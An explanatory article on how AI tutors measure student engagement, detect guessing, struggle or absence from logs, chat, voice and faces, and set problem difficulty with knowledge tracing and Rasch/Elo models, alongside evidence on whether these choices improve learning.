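# Motivational Messages and Difficulty Adjustment in AI Tutors: How Engagement Is Measured, Steered and Related to Learning

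## AI tutors, engagement and the three outcomes that matter

An AI tutor is a teaching program whose dialogue comes from a large language model, software that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The tutor usually accompanies lessons or exercises. A student who gets a fraction problem wrong can open a chat window, ask why, and read a reply about that mistake. Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023, works like this across several school subjects, and Rori teaches mathematics over WhatsApp. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* separates tools built for teaching from general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. In practice the two overlap, because a page of instructions can turn a general-purpose model into a tutor of sorts.

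Computer tutors are much older than language models. Intelligent tutoring systems date from the late 1960s and have hand-built parts: a model of the subject, a model of the student, a set of teaching rules and an interface. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes most of them as problem sets that adapt to the student and offer hints. A few, such as AutoTutor, could hold a conversation, but they were expensive to write. AI tutors built on language models are cheap to set up and can discuss almost any subject, but they typically lack the older systems' models of the subject, the student and teaching, according to *Not All Students Engage Alike* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Unless its designers add a student model, an AI tutor can produce a fluent explanation without any running estimate of what the student already knows.

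Tutors of both kinds can respond to how a student is behaving as well as to whether an answer is right. The response may be a word of encouragement, a reminder to come back tomorrow, an unrequested hint, or an easier or harder problem. Designers use these engagement-driven interventions because many students who receive an AI tutor barely use it. Even in the university classes with the highest adoption, Chen and colleagues found that 39% of 11,406 students never opened the tutor all semester. In school trials, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reported light use of Khanmigo, and *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reported very light use of an AI reading tutor.

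### The loop that the interventions share

Underneath all of these interventions runs the same cycle. The program records behaviour, infers a state, chooses an action, observes a result and adjusts.

Leila, an invented student, has to add 3/4 and 1/6. She enters 4/10, sees that it is wrong, and enters 4/24. She gives both answers within three seconds, then stops typing.

The log now shows two wrong answers with their times, no hint requests, and a growing period of inactivity. These behavioural signals are all the program has. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* distinguishes steps, such as typing an answer, which a computer can observe on the screen, from learning events, which happen in the student's mind and can't be observed. So the program has to infer what is happening with Leila. She may be guessing. She may be stuck, since a student gets 4/10 by adding the numerators and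 adding the denominators, and her quick first answer could be an honest misunderstanding. Or she may have left the room.

The tutor then has to choose an action. VanLehn describes tutoring systems as having two loops. The inner loop runs once for each step and covers hints and encouragement, while the outer loop runs once for each task and covers picking an easier problem. Existing systems respond differently to the same behaviour. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a widely used school program, offers a hint after two incorrect steps in a row, so Leila would get one. Andes, a physics tutor, marks each step right or wrong but gives a hint only when the student clicks for it, so she would not get one.

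Suppose the program swaps in an easier problem, 1/5 + 2/5, and Leila types 3/5 eight seconds later. Whether this counts as a success depends on the designers' goal. She is working again and has answered correctly, but nobody knows yet whether she can add 3/4 and 1/6.

The last stage is adjustment. In many systems people do it, by rewriting the rules between one version and the next. Others leave it to an algorithm, and a common choice is a contextual bandit. This is an algorithm that picks one of several actions for each situation, observes a reward (a number that it is built to make as large as possible) and shifts towards the actions that paid best. For students who answer fast, get it wrong and go quiet, the actions might be an encouraging message, a hint and an easier problem. The reward might be 1 if the student types anything within a minute and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version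 the algorithm keeps an average reward for each action and updates it after every try:

new average = old average + (reward − old average) / number of tries

An action that worked in six of nine tries has an average of 0.67; if the tenth try works, the average rises to 0.70. The algorithm gives most students the action with the highest average and occasionally tries the others, in case their early results were bad luck. "Contextual" means the algorithm learns separately for different situations, so a student who works slowly and then stops may get a different action from other students.

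A simple bandit of this kind scores an action by its immediate result. Reinforcement learning, the broader family of methods that learn from rewards, can also account for how an action changes later situations. It maximises a running total, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This could make a large difference for Leila. The easier problem gets her typing again, but she will meet unlike denominators next week too, and a hint that makes her uncomfortable for a minute today might lead to a higher total reward over the month. With γ close to 1 and enough data, reinforcement learning can detect that delayed benefit, which a bandit with a one-minute reward cannot do.

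Both methods maximise whatever number the designers supply. The designers want Leila to be able to add fractions on her own in a fortnight's time, but the algorithm needs a number within minutes. So they supply a proxy, a measure that stands in for what they care about because it is quicker or easier to observe. "Typed something within a minute" is a proxy for learning, but it directly measures a form of engagement.

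### What engagement means and what a log can show

Engagement is what a student does with a tutor and how much effort goes into it. *School Engagement* (Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, 2004) sorted the research into three kinds of engagement. Behavioural engagement is participation, such as turning up, attempting the work and persisting. Emotional engagement is how the student reacts, such as with interest, boredom or anxiety. Cognitive engagement is the willingness to make the effort that difficult ideas and skills require. The review also found that researchers listed "effort" under both behavioural and cognitive engagement, without separating the effort of simply doing the work from the effort of mastering it. A student who spends forty minutes pasting questions into a chat window and copying out the replies puts a lot of effort into doing the work but almost none into mastering it.

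Logged minutes measure only behavioural engagement, and do so poorly. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) describes time on task as time spent directing mental effort at the task, which is less than elapsed time. If Leila looks out of the window for a minute with the page open, a simple timer still counts that minute. Researchers who study intelligent tutoring systems often count correctly completed steps instead, and *Brief but Impactful* (2026) calls that count a robust proxy for motivation and progress. Idling is less likely to inflate this count, but the count also reflects skill, because a student who already knows the material completes more steps with the same effort.

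Chen and colleagues tried to measure cognitive engagement from chat logs. For behaviour, they counted the turns in each conversation, the minutes per turn and the words per message. For cognition, they counted pasted questions, demands for a direct answer, and questions about how or why something works, relying largely on keywords. They left out emotion because they had no reliable way to infer it from the logs. An algorithm then grouped 113,255 conversations into four types, one of which, about a tenth of the total, they labelled shallow. Shallow conversations differed from routine study conversations by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average) in the number of turns, and by more than two in pasting. Some of that contrast comes from the method, since the algorithm grouped the conversations by these same features. Still, it would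 have been hard to tell the two types apart from the number of turns alone.

Researchers also use "engagement" to mean different things. Robinson and colleagues call minutes on the platform "usage" and reserve "engagement" for the number of stories a child reads, while other teams would call both engagement. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) notes that empirical studies often treat engagement as a single, loosely defined thing. A claim that a message "raised engagement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

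### Use, performance with the tutor, and performance without it

Even a perfect measure of engagement would not measure learning. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) scored the two separately in a large collection of practice logs. It based the engagement score on whether students kept their later sessions going and finished the items, and the mastery score on their accuracy on later first attempts made without help. Grouping students by study habits distinguished those who stayed active, but not those who knew more.

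AI tutoring has three outcomes that should be kept separate. The first is use, which includes time spent, attempts made and return visits. The second is performance with the tutor, meaning how well students solve problems while help is available. The third is what students can do on their own, which requires an unaided test, taken without the tutor or any other AI. An unaided test given days or weeks after practice is called a delayed test, and it also measures how much students have retained. The figures below are invented, for four versions of the same mathematics course.

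| Version of the course | Use per week | Practice problems right, with any help on offer | Unaided test two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises only, no AI tutor | 40 minutes | 60% | 55% |
| Tutor gives answers on request | 45 minutes | 90% | 47% |
| Tutor gives hints only | 35 minutes | 70% | 63% |
| Tutor gives easy problems and rewards daily use | 80 minutes | 85% | 54% |

A company that compares the four versions by minutes of use would choose the one with easy problems and daily rewards, while a teacher who compares practice scores would choose the one that gives answers. The hints-only version has the best test result, although students use it the least.

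Use and performance moved in opposite directions in *From Dialogue to Task* (2026). Students who talked to an AI after a wrong answer were less likely to carry on practising, but those who did carry on were more often right on the next attempt. The students who carried on may simply have been the stronger ones.

There is firmer evidence that performance with help differs from performance without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students one of two GPT-4 tutors or neither. A tutor resembling ordinary ChatGPT raised grades on practice problems by 48%, while one with instructions meant to protect learning raised them by 127%. On an exam taken without the tutors, students who had used the ChatGPT-like version scored 17% worse than students who had used neither. Students who had used the protected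 version largely avoided that drop, but their exam scores showed no gain comparable to the one in practice.

The exam in that experiment came minutes after practice, in the same session, as *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out. It was unaided but not delayed, so it cannot show what students retained. A similar limit applies to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment in which 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems and one group had an AI assistant for part of the time. Both groups worked on the same set of problems alone, and the group that had used the assistant did worse on them and gave up more readily.

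Delayed tests are scarcer, and their results conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores, with most of the gain remaining a week later. It also describes one by Barcaui in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test after 45 days. AI help therefore has no fixed effect on later ability, and neither usage nor practice scores can substitute for testing that ability directly.

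### How a trial measures an effect

A log can record all three outcomes without showing what caused them. In a trial of an AI tutor for GCSE science (the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16), *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that each extra question a student answered on the platform was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. The study warns against concluding that answering more questions caused the higher marks. Keen students answer more questions, and they might have scored higher anyway.

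A randomized trial deals with this by assigning the tutor at random, so that the groups differ only by luck at the start. Researchers often randomize whole classes or year groups so that students with and without the tutor don't share a classroom. For the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low randomly picked one or two of the three grades in each of 18 Tennessee middle schools to use the program in remedial mathematics sessions.

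Researchers compare results across different tests by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. If the tutor group averages 62 points, the other group averages 60, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect is 2/20, or 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring programs at roughly 0.3 SD and the usual range for mathematics practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD. The gain in the Contractor and Reyes experiment was 0.27 SD.

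Some students who are given a tutor ignore it. Researchers usually deal with this by analysing students by assigned group ("intention to treat"). They compare everyone randomly assigned the tutor with everyone who was not, regardless of who used it. Counting only the actual users would again select for keen students. The problem was subtler in the Tennessee trial, where students left the remedial sessions once their scores rose far enough. Dropping them from the analysis would have removed the students the program had helped most. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in their assigned group, even though by the final term 40% of the sample no longer had a place in the sessions.

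Including assigned students who don't use the tutor pulls the estimated effect towards zero. A rough correction is to divide the estimate by the increase in use that assignment caused. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), permission to use AI raised the share of students who used it by 65.9 percentage points. If a trial with the same increase found an effect of 0.10 SD across everyone assigned, the implied effect on students who used the tool because they were assigned to it would be 0.10 divided by 0.659, or about 0.15 SD. This correction is valid only if assignment affects scores solely through use of the tool, which may not hold when, for instance, the tutor comes with new exercises or a more structured lesson.

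## How a tutor infers that a student is guessing, stuck or absent

A tutor that reacts to behaviour has to decide whether a student like Leila is guessing, stuck or absent, because each case calls for a different response. Most systems first condense the log into a few signals, then use a rule or a trained model to give a stretch of work a label such as "guessing".

### From log entries to signals

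A log is a list of events with times. In Moodle, course software that many universities use, each row records which part of a course a student opened, what the student did there and when. In *Detection of Disengagement from Voluntary Quizzes*, Parsaeifard, Imhof and colleagues (2025) grouped such rows by day, added the days without activity, and calculated the gaps between consecutive events. This reduced the clicks to a few numbers, such as the longest and average gaps. Tutors usually work with seconds instead of days, but the conversion is much the same.

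The most common signals are response time, correctness, hint requests, repeated attempts at the same skill, and pauses. A programming tutor can also log code edits, and any tutor with a chat window can use the wording of the student's messages.

Like Leila's fast wrong answers, several other signals are ambiguous. A student may ask for a hint to learn from it or just to collect the answer. A student who rewrites the same line of code four times may be testing carefully or making changes at random, and one who is silent for five minutes may be working on paper or away from the computer. Detection rules therefore combine signals or set thresholds extreme enough to make the innocent explanation less likely.

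### Rules for guessing, being stuck and drifting off

Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, give a full set of such rules for three behaviours, with thresholds based on earlier research. Gaming the system means getting through exercises by guessing quickly or asking for hints until the answer appears. Wheel-spinning means practising the same skill many times without learning it. Off-task behaviour means taking a break from the work mid-session.

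| Label | The student meets any one of these conditions |
|---|---|
| Gaming | Gives a wrong answer in under 2 seconds; asks for the hint that reveals the answer on the first attempt; uses at least three hints in five consecutive steps, with response times under 30 seconds |
| Wheel-spinning | Makes more than 10 attempts at a skill without three correct answers in a row; makes more than 8 attempts with an accuracy below 0.35 |
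| Off-task | Pauses for more than 5 but less than 30 minutes |

A session counts as engaged if it has no gaming or wheel-spinning and is less than 10% off-task. Sessions with overlapping or unclear patterns count as mixed.

If Leila gave either of her wrong answers in less than two seconds, the rules flag her as gaming on that evidence alone, even if she made an honest mistake. She can't yet count as wheel-spinning, or stuck, because that requires a record of failure over at least nine attempts at one skill. Struggling students may therefore be mislabeled as gaming well before they could qualify as stuck.

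Meng and Lin checked the rules' labels on 100 sessions from ASSISTments, an online mathematics practice platform. Two people independently labelled each session from a summary of its log, without seeing the rules' label. They agreed on 84 sessions, and the rules' label matched theirs on 68 of those (81%).

The errors were concentrated in the gaming label. Whenever the rules labelled a session engaged, wheel-spinning or off-task, the coders agreed, although only five of these sessions were off-task. The rules flagged 21 of the 84 sessions as gaming, but the coders confirmed only 9. They judged the other 12 to be wheel-spinning (7), mixed (4) or off-task (1). Many of the disputed sessions involved a single skill, wrong answers and hint use. With only 21 flagged sessions, the true share of correct gaming flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 63%.

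Meng and Lin stratified their sample, so the 81% does not estimate how often the rules would be right in an ordinary class. They drew 25 sessions from each of the groups the rules had labelled engaged, gaming and wheel-spinning, and 25 from a combined off-task and mixed group. In the full set of 6,866 sessions, the rules flagged 7.4% as gaming and 1.9% as wheel-spinning. The result for gaming flags applies better to the full set because it concerns only sessions with that flag. If it held there, fewer than half of the roughly 500 sessions flagged as gaming would involve gaming.

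Even a perfect match between the coders and the rules would not establish what the students were doing. The coders read summaries of the same kinds of log data that the rules use, and never saw or questioned a student. Their agreement with the rules shows only that the rules classify a log much as a person would.

### What the confusion costs

A tutor that treats a student as guessing will usually make guessing harder, for example by withholding the final hint, imposing a delay or asking the student to slow down and think. A student who has failed at a skill nine times then loses help when they most need it, and may take the message as an accusation. If the rate in the validation sample held, 33 of every 100 gaming flags would go to students who are wheel-spinning.

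The opposite mistake is also harmful. If the program treats a guesser as stuck, it may show them a worked solution, and they may learn that guessing gets them the answer. When the evidence is this ambiguous, a response that suits both students is safer. For example, the tutor could ask, "How did you get 4/10?" This gives a stuck student a chance to reveal the misconception, and a guesser can't answer it by clicking.

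Thresholds also transfer poorly between platforms. The gaming rules flagged 3.9% of sessions in a later ASSISTments dataset and 31.2% in data from Eedi, another mathematics platform. The wheel-spinning rules flagged no sessions in either. Eedi's students may guess more, but an eightfold difference is large, and students can click on one of several options faster than they can type a fraction, so a two-second threshold isn't equivalent for both. A developer who copies the thresholds without checking them against local sessions won't know whether a high rate reflects more guessing or a different answer format.

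### Absence over days and weeks

The off-task rule applies only up to 30 minutes. Beyond that, the student's activity over days and weeks is useful for predicting whether they will come back.

Parsaeifard and colleagues trained eight algorithms on quiz logs from 42 courses at a distance-learning university to detect which students would leave voluntary quizzes unfinished. The best one found about 85% of them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of disengaged students it flagged and the share of other students it did not flag, was 91%. That implies it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the other students, a far better record than that of the gaming flags. The task is easier in one respect, because a quiz is either submitted or not, so nobody has to judge what the student was thinking.

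Weekly gaps are harder to interpret. In *From Heuristics to Analytics*, Qiu, Thomas and colleagues studied the logs of 425 middle school students who used a mathematics tutor. They found that 98% of the students had at least one week with no practice, and the average student had four. An empty week is normal and may reflect a holiday or a teacher's plans. Models that used several features of the log predicted the next week's minutes of practice and newly mastered skills with 22–33% less error than simple rules of thumb. Recent activity mattered most for predicting minutes, while predictions of new skills relied more on estimates of the student's ability and the difficulty of the material. These forecasts can help a teacher decide whom to check on, but they don't explain why a student is likely to stay away.

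### The older detectors

*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research from the 1970s in which some students using computer tutors took the correct answer from the feedback and ignored the rest. Ryan Baker and colleagues named this kind of exploitation "gaming the system" in 2004, and Joseph Beck and Yue Gong described wheel-spinning in 2013.

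Many early detectors were built from classroom observations. Trained observers watched students at work and noted who seemed to be gaming the system, bored or confused. Researchers matched these notes to the logs from the same moments and trained a model to predict the observers' labels from the logs alone. Vanacore and colleagues argue that this gives the older detectors an advantage over language models, whose training data contained no such observations. It takes less work to have people label short replays of the logs, as Zhang and colleagues did with clips of eight actions each.

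Their review also offers a reason why gaming rates differ so much between platforms. Earlier studies typically found gaming in 3–10% of cases, but the figure was 20–40% in some tutoring systems that break problems into steps and offer hints. One of these studies found that features of the software, such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints, accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times the share explained by student traits such as interest in mathematics. If one exercise produces a cluster of gaming flags, revising it may help more than intervening with the students.

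Students who game a tutor may still be thinking. Zhang and colleagues asked ten students, nine of them undergraduates, to think aloud while they used a chemistry tutor. In clips that coders labelled as gaming, the students spoke an average of 105 words, against 74 in other clips. They were also more likely to be working through information on the screen or noticing an error, and less likely to be planning. The sample was very small, and some of the extra words may be hints read aloud. Still, the pattern fits a student who is making an effort but reacting to each piece of feedback instead of working out an approach. Help with planning may do such a student more good than a reprimand.

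### Putting the inferred state into the prompt

For years, researchers mostly logged the output of these detectors and seldom used it to shape teaching, according to Vanacore and colleagues. Language models make the output easier to use because a developer can include it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies.

In Leila's case, a detector might estimate a 40% chance that she is guessing, and a separate model of her knowledge might estimate a 20% chance that she has learned to add fractions with unlike denominators. The program adds both numbers to the prompt, along with an instruction to ask how she got her answer before giving a hint. The language model then only has to phrase the question. Including a probability is better than including only a label, because the instructions can treat a 40% chance of guessing differently from a 90% chance.

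Vanacore and colleagues describe a fuller version of this design. If a student has probably only slipped, the prompt calls for brief encouragement and a suggestion to check the work. If the student probably hasn't mastered the skill, it calls for a few diagnostic questions. The answers help determine whether the student gets a targeted hint, a worked example or a return to earlier material.

A language model may not use information about the student even when the prompt includes it. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) compared three models' replies to 75 real situations from a tutoring system, with and without details such as the student's errors or the skills involved. Only Llama3-70B adapted to student errors to a statistically significant degree. All three models are now old, and current ones may do better. A developer can still test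 a current model in a similar way, by changing "guessing" to "stuck" in the prompt and checking whether the reply changes.

Meng and Lin built their simulated students to test how tutors treat students in different states before involving real students. They used language models to simulate engaged, gaming, wheel-spinning, off-task and mixed students, and had five AI tutors respond to each type in 40 sessions. Another language model scored the tutors on relevance, support for the student's thinking, and success in drawing the student back into the work. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores differed by only about 0.01 to 0.03 between student states, and the ranking of the five tutors did not change.

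The nearly flat scores do not establish that the tutors handle guessers as well as keen students, because both the simulated students and the automatic scoring had weaknesses. When Meng and Lin prompted GPT-4o to play each state, a classifier identified the intended state 76% of the time, against 20% by chance, but the response times were unrealistic. A smaller model trained on real sessions produced more realistic timing, but the classifier identified its intended state only 30% of the time. The automatic relevance scores initially correlated at only 0.33 with human ratings, which rose to 0.61 after the researchers rewrote the criterion. The scoring also overrated sessions with disengaged students slightly more than sessions with engaged ones, so the scores may be nearly flat partly because it missed differences between them.

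### Asking the language model to read the chat

An AI tutor can also have a language model judge the student's messages directly, without a separate detector. The model's accuracy depends heavily on the question it is asked and on how much text it judges at once.

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on conversations between university students and AI tools. Models rated, among other things, whether students were exploring ideas or seeking answers, and how much they resisted hints.

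| Who rated, and how | Exploring or answer-seeking: exact match | Resisting hints: exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one exchange at a time | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5, whole conversation at once | 19% | 47% |
| A second human | 59% | 60% |

The first two rows compare GPT-5 with human ratings, and the last compares two humans on a smaller set of conversations. When GPT-5 rated one exchange at a time, it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This is encouraging for live tutoring, where messages arrive one by one. But the task is uncertain, since two people reading the same conversation gave different ratings about 40% of the time. They were also judging text, where "Just tell me the answer" could come from a student who wants to finish quickly or from one who has tried everything.

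Agreement rises sharply when the definition is narrow. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, had a language model look for confusion in chats from a university AI course. They counted a student as confused only if a follow-up message repeated a question, rephrased the same confusion or showed the same error again. On 150 pairs of exchanges, the model's labels agreed with those of two human coders at a kappa of 0.92 to 0.95. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

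The narrow definition misses a lot of confusion. It could never count a student's first message as confused, and a student who is lost and writes nothing leaves no text to label. The study's measure of understanding, by contrast, was too broad. It counted students as having understood if they moved on to a new topic without showing further confusion, and Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge that some of these students may have given up.

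Emotion is harder to verify than a repeated question. In *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025), three language models labelled the emotions in 16,986 turns of conversation with a programming tutor. Their combined labels identified confusion in 22% of student turns and frustration in 9%. No human labelled a sample for comparison, so the accuracy of these percentages is unknown. Combining the labels reduces the effect of one model's errors, but it can't remove a mistake that all three share.

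Some mistakes may fall mainly on particular groups of students. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a 2025 paper on African American Vernacular English, links emotion AI to stereotypes of anger. A tutor with this bias could keep trying to calm students who aren't upset. One safeguard is to limit the model to what the student has written. *Learning to Prompt* (2026), a project on high school tutoring, instructs its automatic evaluator not to infer any intent or emotion that the student has not explicitly expressed. The evaluator will miss unstated frustration, but it will raise fewer false alarms.

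### Emotion in the voice and face

Microphones and cameras could in principle pick up signals that students don't put in writing. But the European Union bans most emotion inference in schools, and recent tests also give technical reasons for caution.

Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested eight models that process speech directly instead of reading a transcript. They recorded 353 questions in synthetic voices, varying separately whether the words and the tone were frustrated. When the words were neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated-sounding clips as frustrated. Human listeners heard short excerpts and judged the tone correctly 65.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

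Seven of the eight models recognised strong acted anger in 73–100% of clips, and the models detected frustration much more easily from wording than from tone. On this evidence, a spoken tutor would probably respond to a student who complains but miss one who only sounds fed up. Training might teach later models to use tone, because in the two models whose inner workings the researchers could examine, traces of the frustrated tone were present in the early processing of the sound and faded before the answer. The frustrated voices were mild and artificial, so real students could be easier or harder to read.

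How accurately AI models identify emotions from students' faces varies widely with the model and the task. *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions* (Wang, Yang and Chen, 2025) tested two small models on 5,000 still images of students watching lessons. With five labels to choose from, the models were right 51% and 55% of the time. They were good at identifying happy students but detected only 1–2% of distracted students, the group it is most important for an engagement system to detect.

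In *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026) found that agreement was barely better than chance (kappa of at most about 0.10) when five older models rated engagement from single webcam frames. GPT-4o gave the same rating in all three runs for only 68% of images. The best models did much better with photographs of whole classrooms (kappa of about 0.60), probably because raised hands and phones are easier to see than attention. Even models trained for the purpose do poorly on rarer states. In *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (2026), four of five such models caught fewer than 40% of the less common frustration cases in webcam video.

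Newer models are better at reading expressions. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that they exceeded the level of expert agreement on fine-grained facial emotion when the scoring did not rely on their written answers alone. In *ConfusionBench* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview correctly sorted about 80% of two-second clips into confused and not confused. That score probably overstates the model's ability, because the researchers had used Gemini to select the candidate confusion clips that experts then reviewed.

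Detecting confusion was harder in continuous video, which is what a working tutor would have. Across ten five-minute recordings, Gemini flagged 201 episodes of confusion, while the annotators marked 101. A tutor that offered help at every flag would interrupt about four times a minute. In one recording, Gemini flagged 22 episodes and the annotators marked one.

More accurate face reading could still help a tutor choose its tone. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026), adding a description of the student's facial cues to the prompt made tutors better at acknowledging how the student seemed to feel. The faces were posed and the tutoring was simulated, so the experiment could not test whether real students would work longer or learn more. Students can also frown while working productively, so a tutor that steps in at every frown may interrupt a student who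 is about to find the answer.

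## How a tutor sets the difficulty of the next problem, and whether it helps

The choice of Leila's next problem depends less on her mood than on what she can already do and how hard the available problems are. The tutor has to estimate both. It also needs a target for how often she should succeed, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

### Estimating what a student knows

Knowledge tracing estimates, after each answer, how likely it is that a student has learned a skill. The classic version is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. It treats a skill as either learned or not learned and uses four numbers. The prior is the current estimate of the probability that the student has the skill. The slip rate is how often a student who has the skill answers wrongly, and the guess rate is how often a student who lacks it answers correctly.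 The learning rate is the chance of learning the skill while working on one problem.

Suppose the prior probability that Leila can add fractions with unlike denominators is 0.40, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. If she answers correctly, either she has the skill and did not slip (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36) or she lacks it and guessed correctly (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). The first explanation accounts for 0.36 of the total 0.48, so the estimate rises to 0.75. She may also have learned the skill during the problem, which adds 15% of the remaining 0.25 and brings the estimate to about 0.79.

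If she answers wrongly, the two explanations are a slip (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04) and a failure without the skill (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48). The estimate drops to 0.04/0.52, or 0.077, and the chance of learning brings it back up to about 0.22. With P as the prior, the general update is:

after a correct answer: Q = P(1 − slip) / [P(1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

after a wrong answer: Q = P × slip / [P × slip + (1 − P)(1 − guess)]

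in both cases: new P = Q + (1 − Q) × learning rate

A second correct answer would take Leila from 0.79 to 0.95, a common threshold for treating a skill as learned. Some tutors use a simpler rule and let a student move on only after a set number of correct answers in a row.

The method uses little of what Leila does. Her 4/10, which probably comes from a misconception, lowers the estimate as much as a typing error would. The standard version also has no term for the difficulty of a problem, so it can help a tutor decide whether to stay on a skill, but not whether the next problem on that skill should be easy or hard.

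### Matching a problem to a target success rate

For that decision, many systems put students and problems on a single scale. In the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, the chance p of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the problem's difficulty, b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − b))

When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Turning the formula round gives the difficulty that produces any chosen success rate:

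b = ability − ln(p / (1 − p))

If Leila's ability is 0.5 and the tutor is set to aim for a 75% success rate, it looks for a problem with a difficulty of about −0.6. For a 90% success rate, it looks for a much easier one, at −1.7.

The Elo method, which comes from chess ratings, keeps these numbers up to date. After each answer, the program compares the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with the chance it had predicted:

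new ability = old ability + K × (result − p)

K controls how fast the estimate moves. With K at 0.4 and a 75% target, a correct answer raises Leila's estimated ability by 0.1 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.3, so three right answers and one wrong one leave it where it started. If she does better than that, the problems get harder. The same comparison can also adjust a problem's difficulty rating, which rises when students miss the problem more often than predicted.

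Students often don't experience the success rate that the designers chose, because the program may misestimate a student's ability or run out of problems at the right level. Even when the method works perfectly, it doesn't show which success rate to aim for, since it can find a problem for a target of 50% as easily as for one of 90%.

### Choosing the target

One influential idea is that people are most engaged when a task is neither too easy nor too hard, so a graph of engagement against difficulty looks like an upside-down U. Researchers have put the peak in very different places. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) reviews a theory that puts it at a 50% chance of success and a study in which online chess players reported most enjoyment at about 20%. Those players had chosen their opponents and knew their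 ratings, unlike students who receive a problem from a tutor.

Another argument for harder practice is that it can improve memory. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower or less accurate but improve what people remember later. Examples include spacing out practice, mixing different types of problem, and recalling an answer instead of rereading it. If Leila does ten problems like 1/5 + 2/5 in a row, she will soon get all of them right without thinking about the denominators. If the tutor mixes in problems like 3/4 + 1/6, she will get more wrong, but she will have to work out which method each problem needs.

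In the Bjorks' account, a difficulty is desirable only if the student knows enough to overcome it, so a page of algebra would not help Leila learn fractions. Their idea doesn't specify a target success rate, but it gives a reason to distrust a high success rate during practice as evidence of learning.

### Experiments that varied the difficulty

Lomas and colleagues tested the upside-down U with Battleship Numberline, a browser game in which players hit ships by estimating where numbers fall on a line. In the first experiment, with 10,478 game sessions, players hit 29% of the smallest ships and 63% of the largest. Those with the largest ships made 34% more estimates and played 18% longer, which came to about 11 seconds because sessions were short.

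Because the game might still have been too hard to reveal the peak, a second experiment with 69,642 sessions added ships covering up to 40% of the line and much longer time limits. Players still stayed longer as the game got easier, and the researchers found no point at which making it easier shortened their play. Variety also mattered, since skilled players stayed longer with a mixed set of 45 fractions than with an easier set of 15.

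Among 1,392 players who made more than 30 estimates with decimals, accuracy improved more slowly for those with large ships, which made the game easier. Lomas and colleagues measured this improvement inside the game, among players who had chosen to keep going, so it is weak evidence about their later ability. Players could also hit a large ship with a rough estimate, which gave them little reason to be more precise.

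A trial with Math Garden, a Dutch practice program for primary schools, appears to contradict this. Jansen, Louwerse and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of experiencing success in math on math anxiety*, assigned 207 children to a control group or to one of three versions of the program for six weeks. Each version adapted to the child's ability, with a target success rate of 60%, 75% or 90%. Children with higher target rates attempted more problems and improved more in mathematics between the tests before and after the trial, but their math anxiety fell no more than the other children's.

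The two results can both be right because the number-line study measured improvement per attempt, whereas the Math Garden trial measured total gain over six weeks. Children with easier problems practised more during that time. If a child gains 0.3 points from each hard problem and 0.2 from each easy one, 60 hard problems yield 18 points and 100 easy ones yield 20. Easier problems can therefore produce a larger total gain when students decide how much to practise, but this advantage disappears when homework fixes the number of problems.

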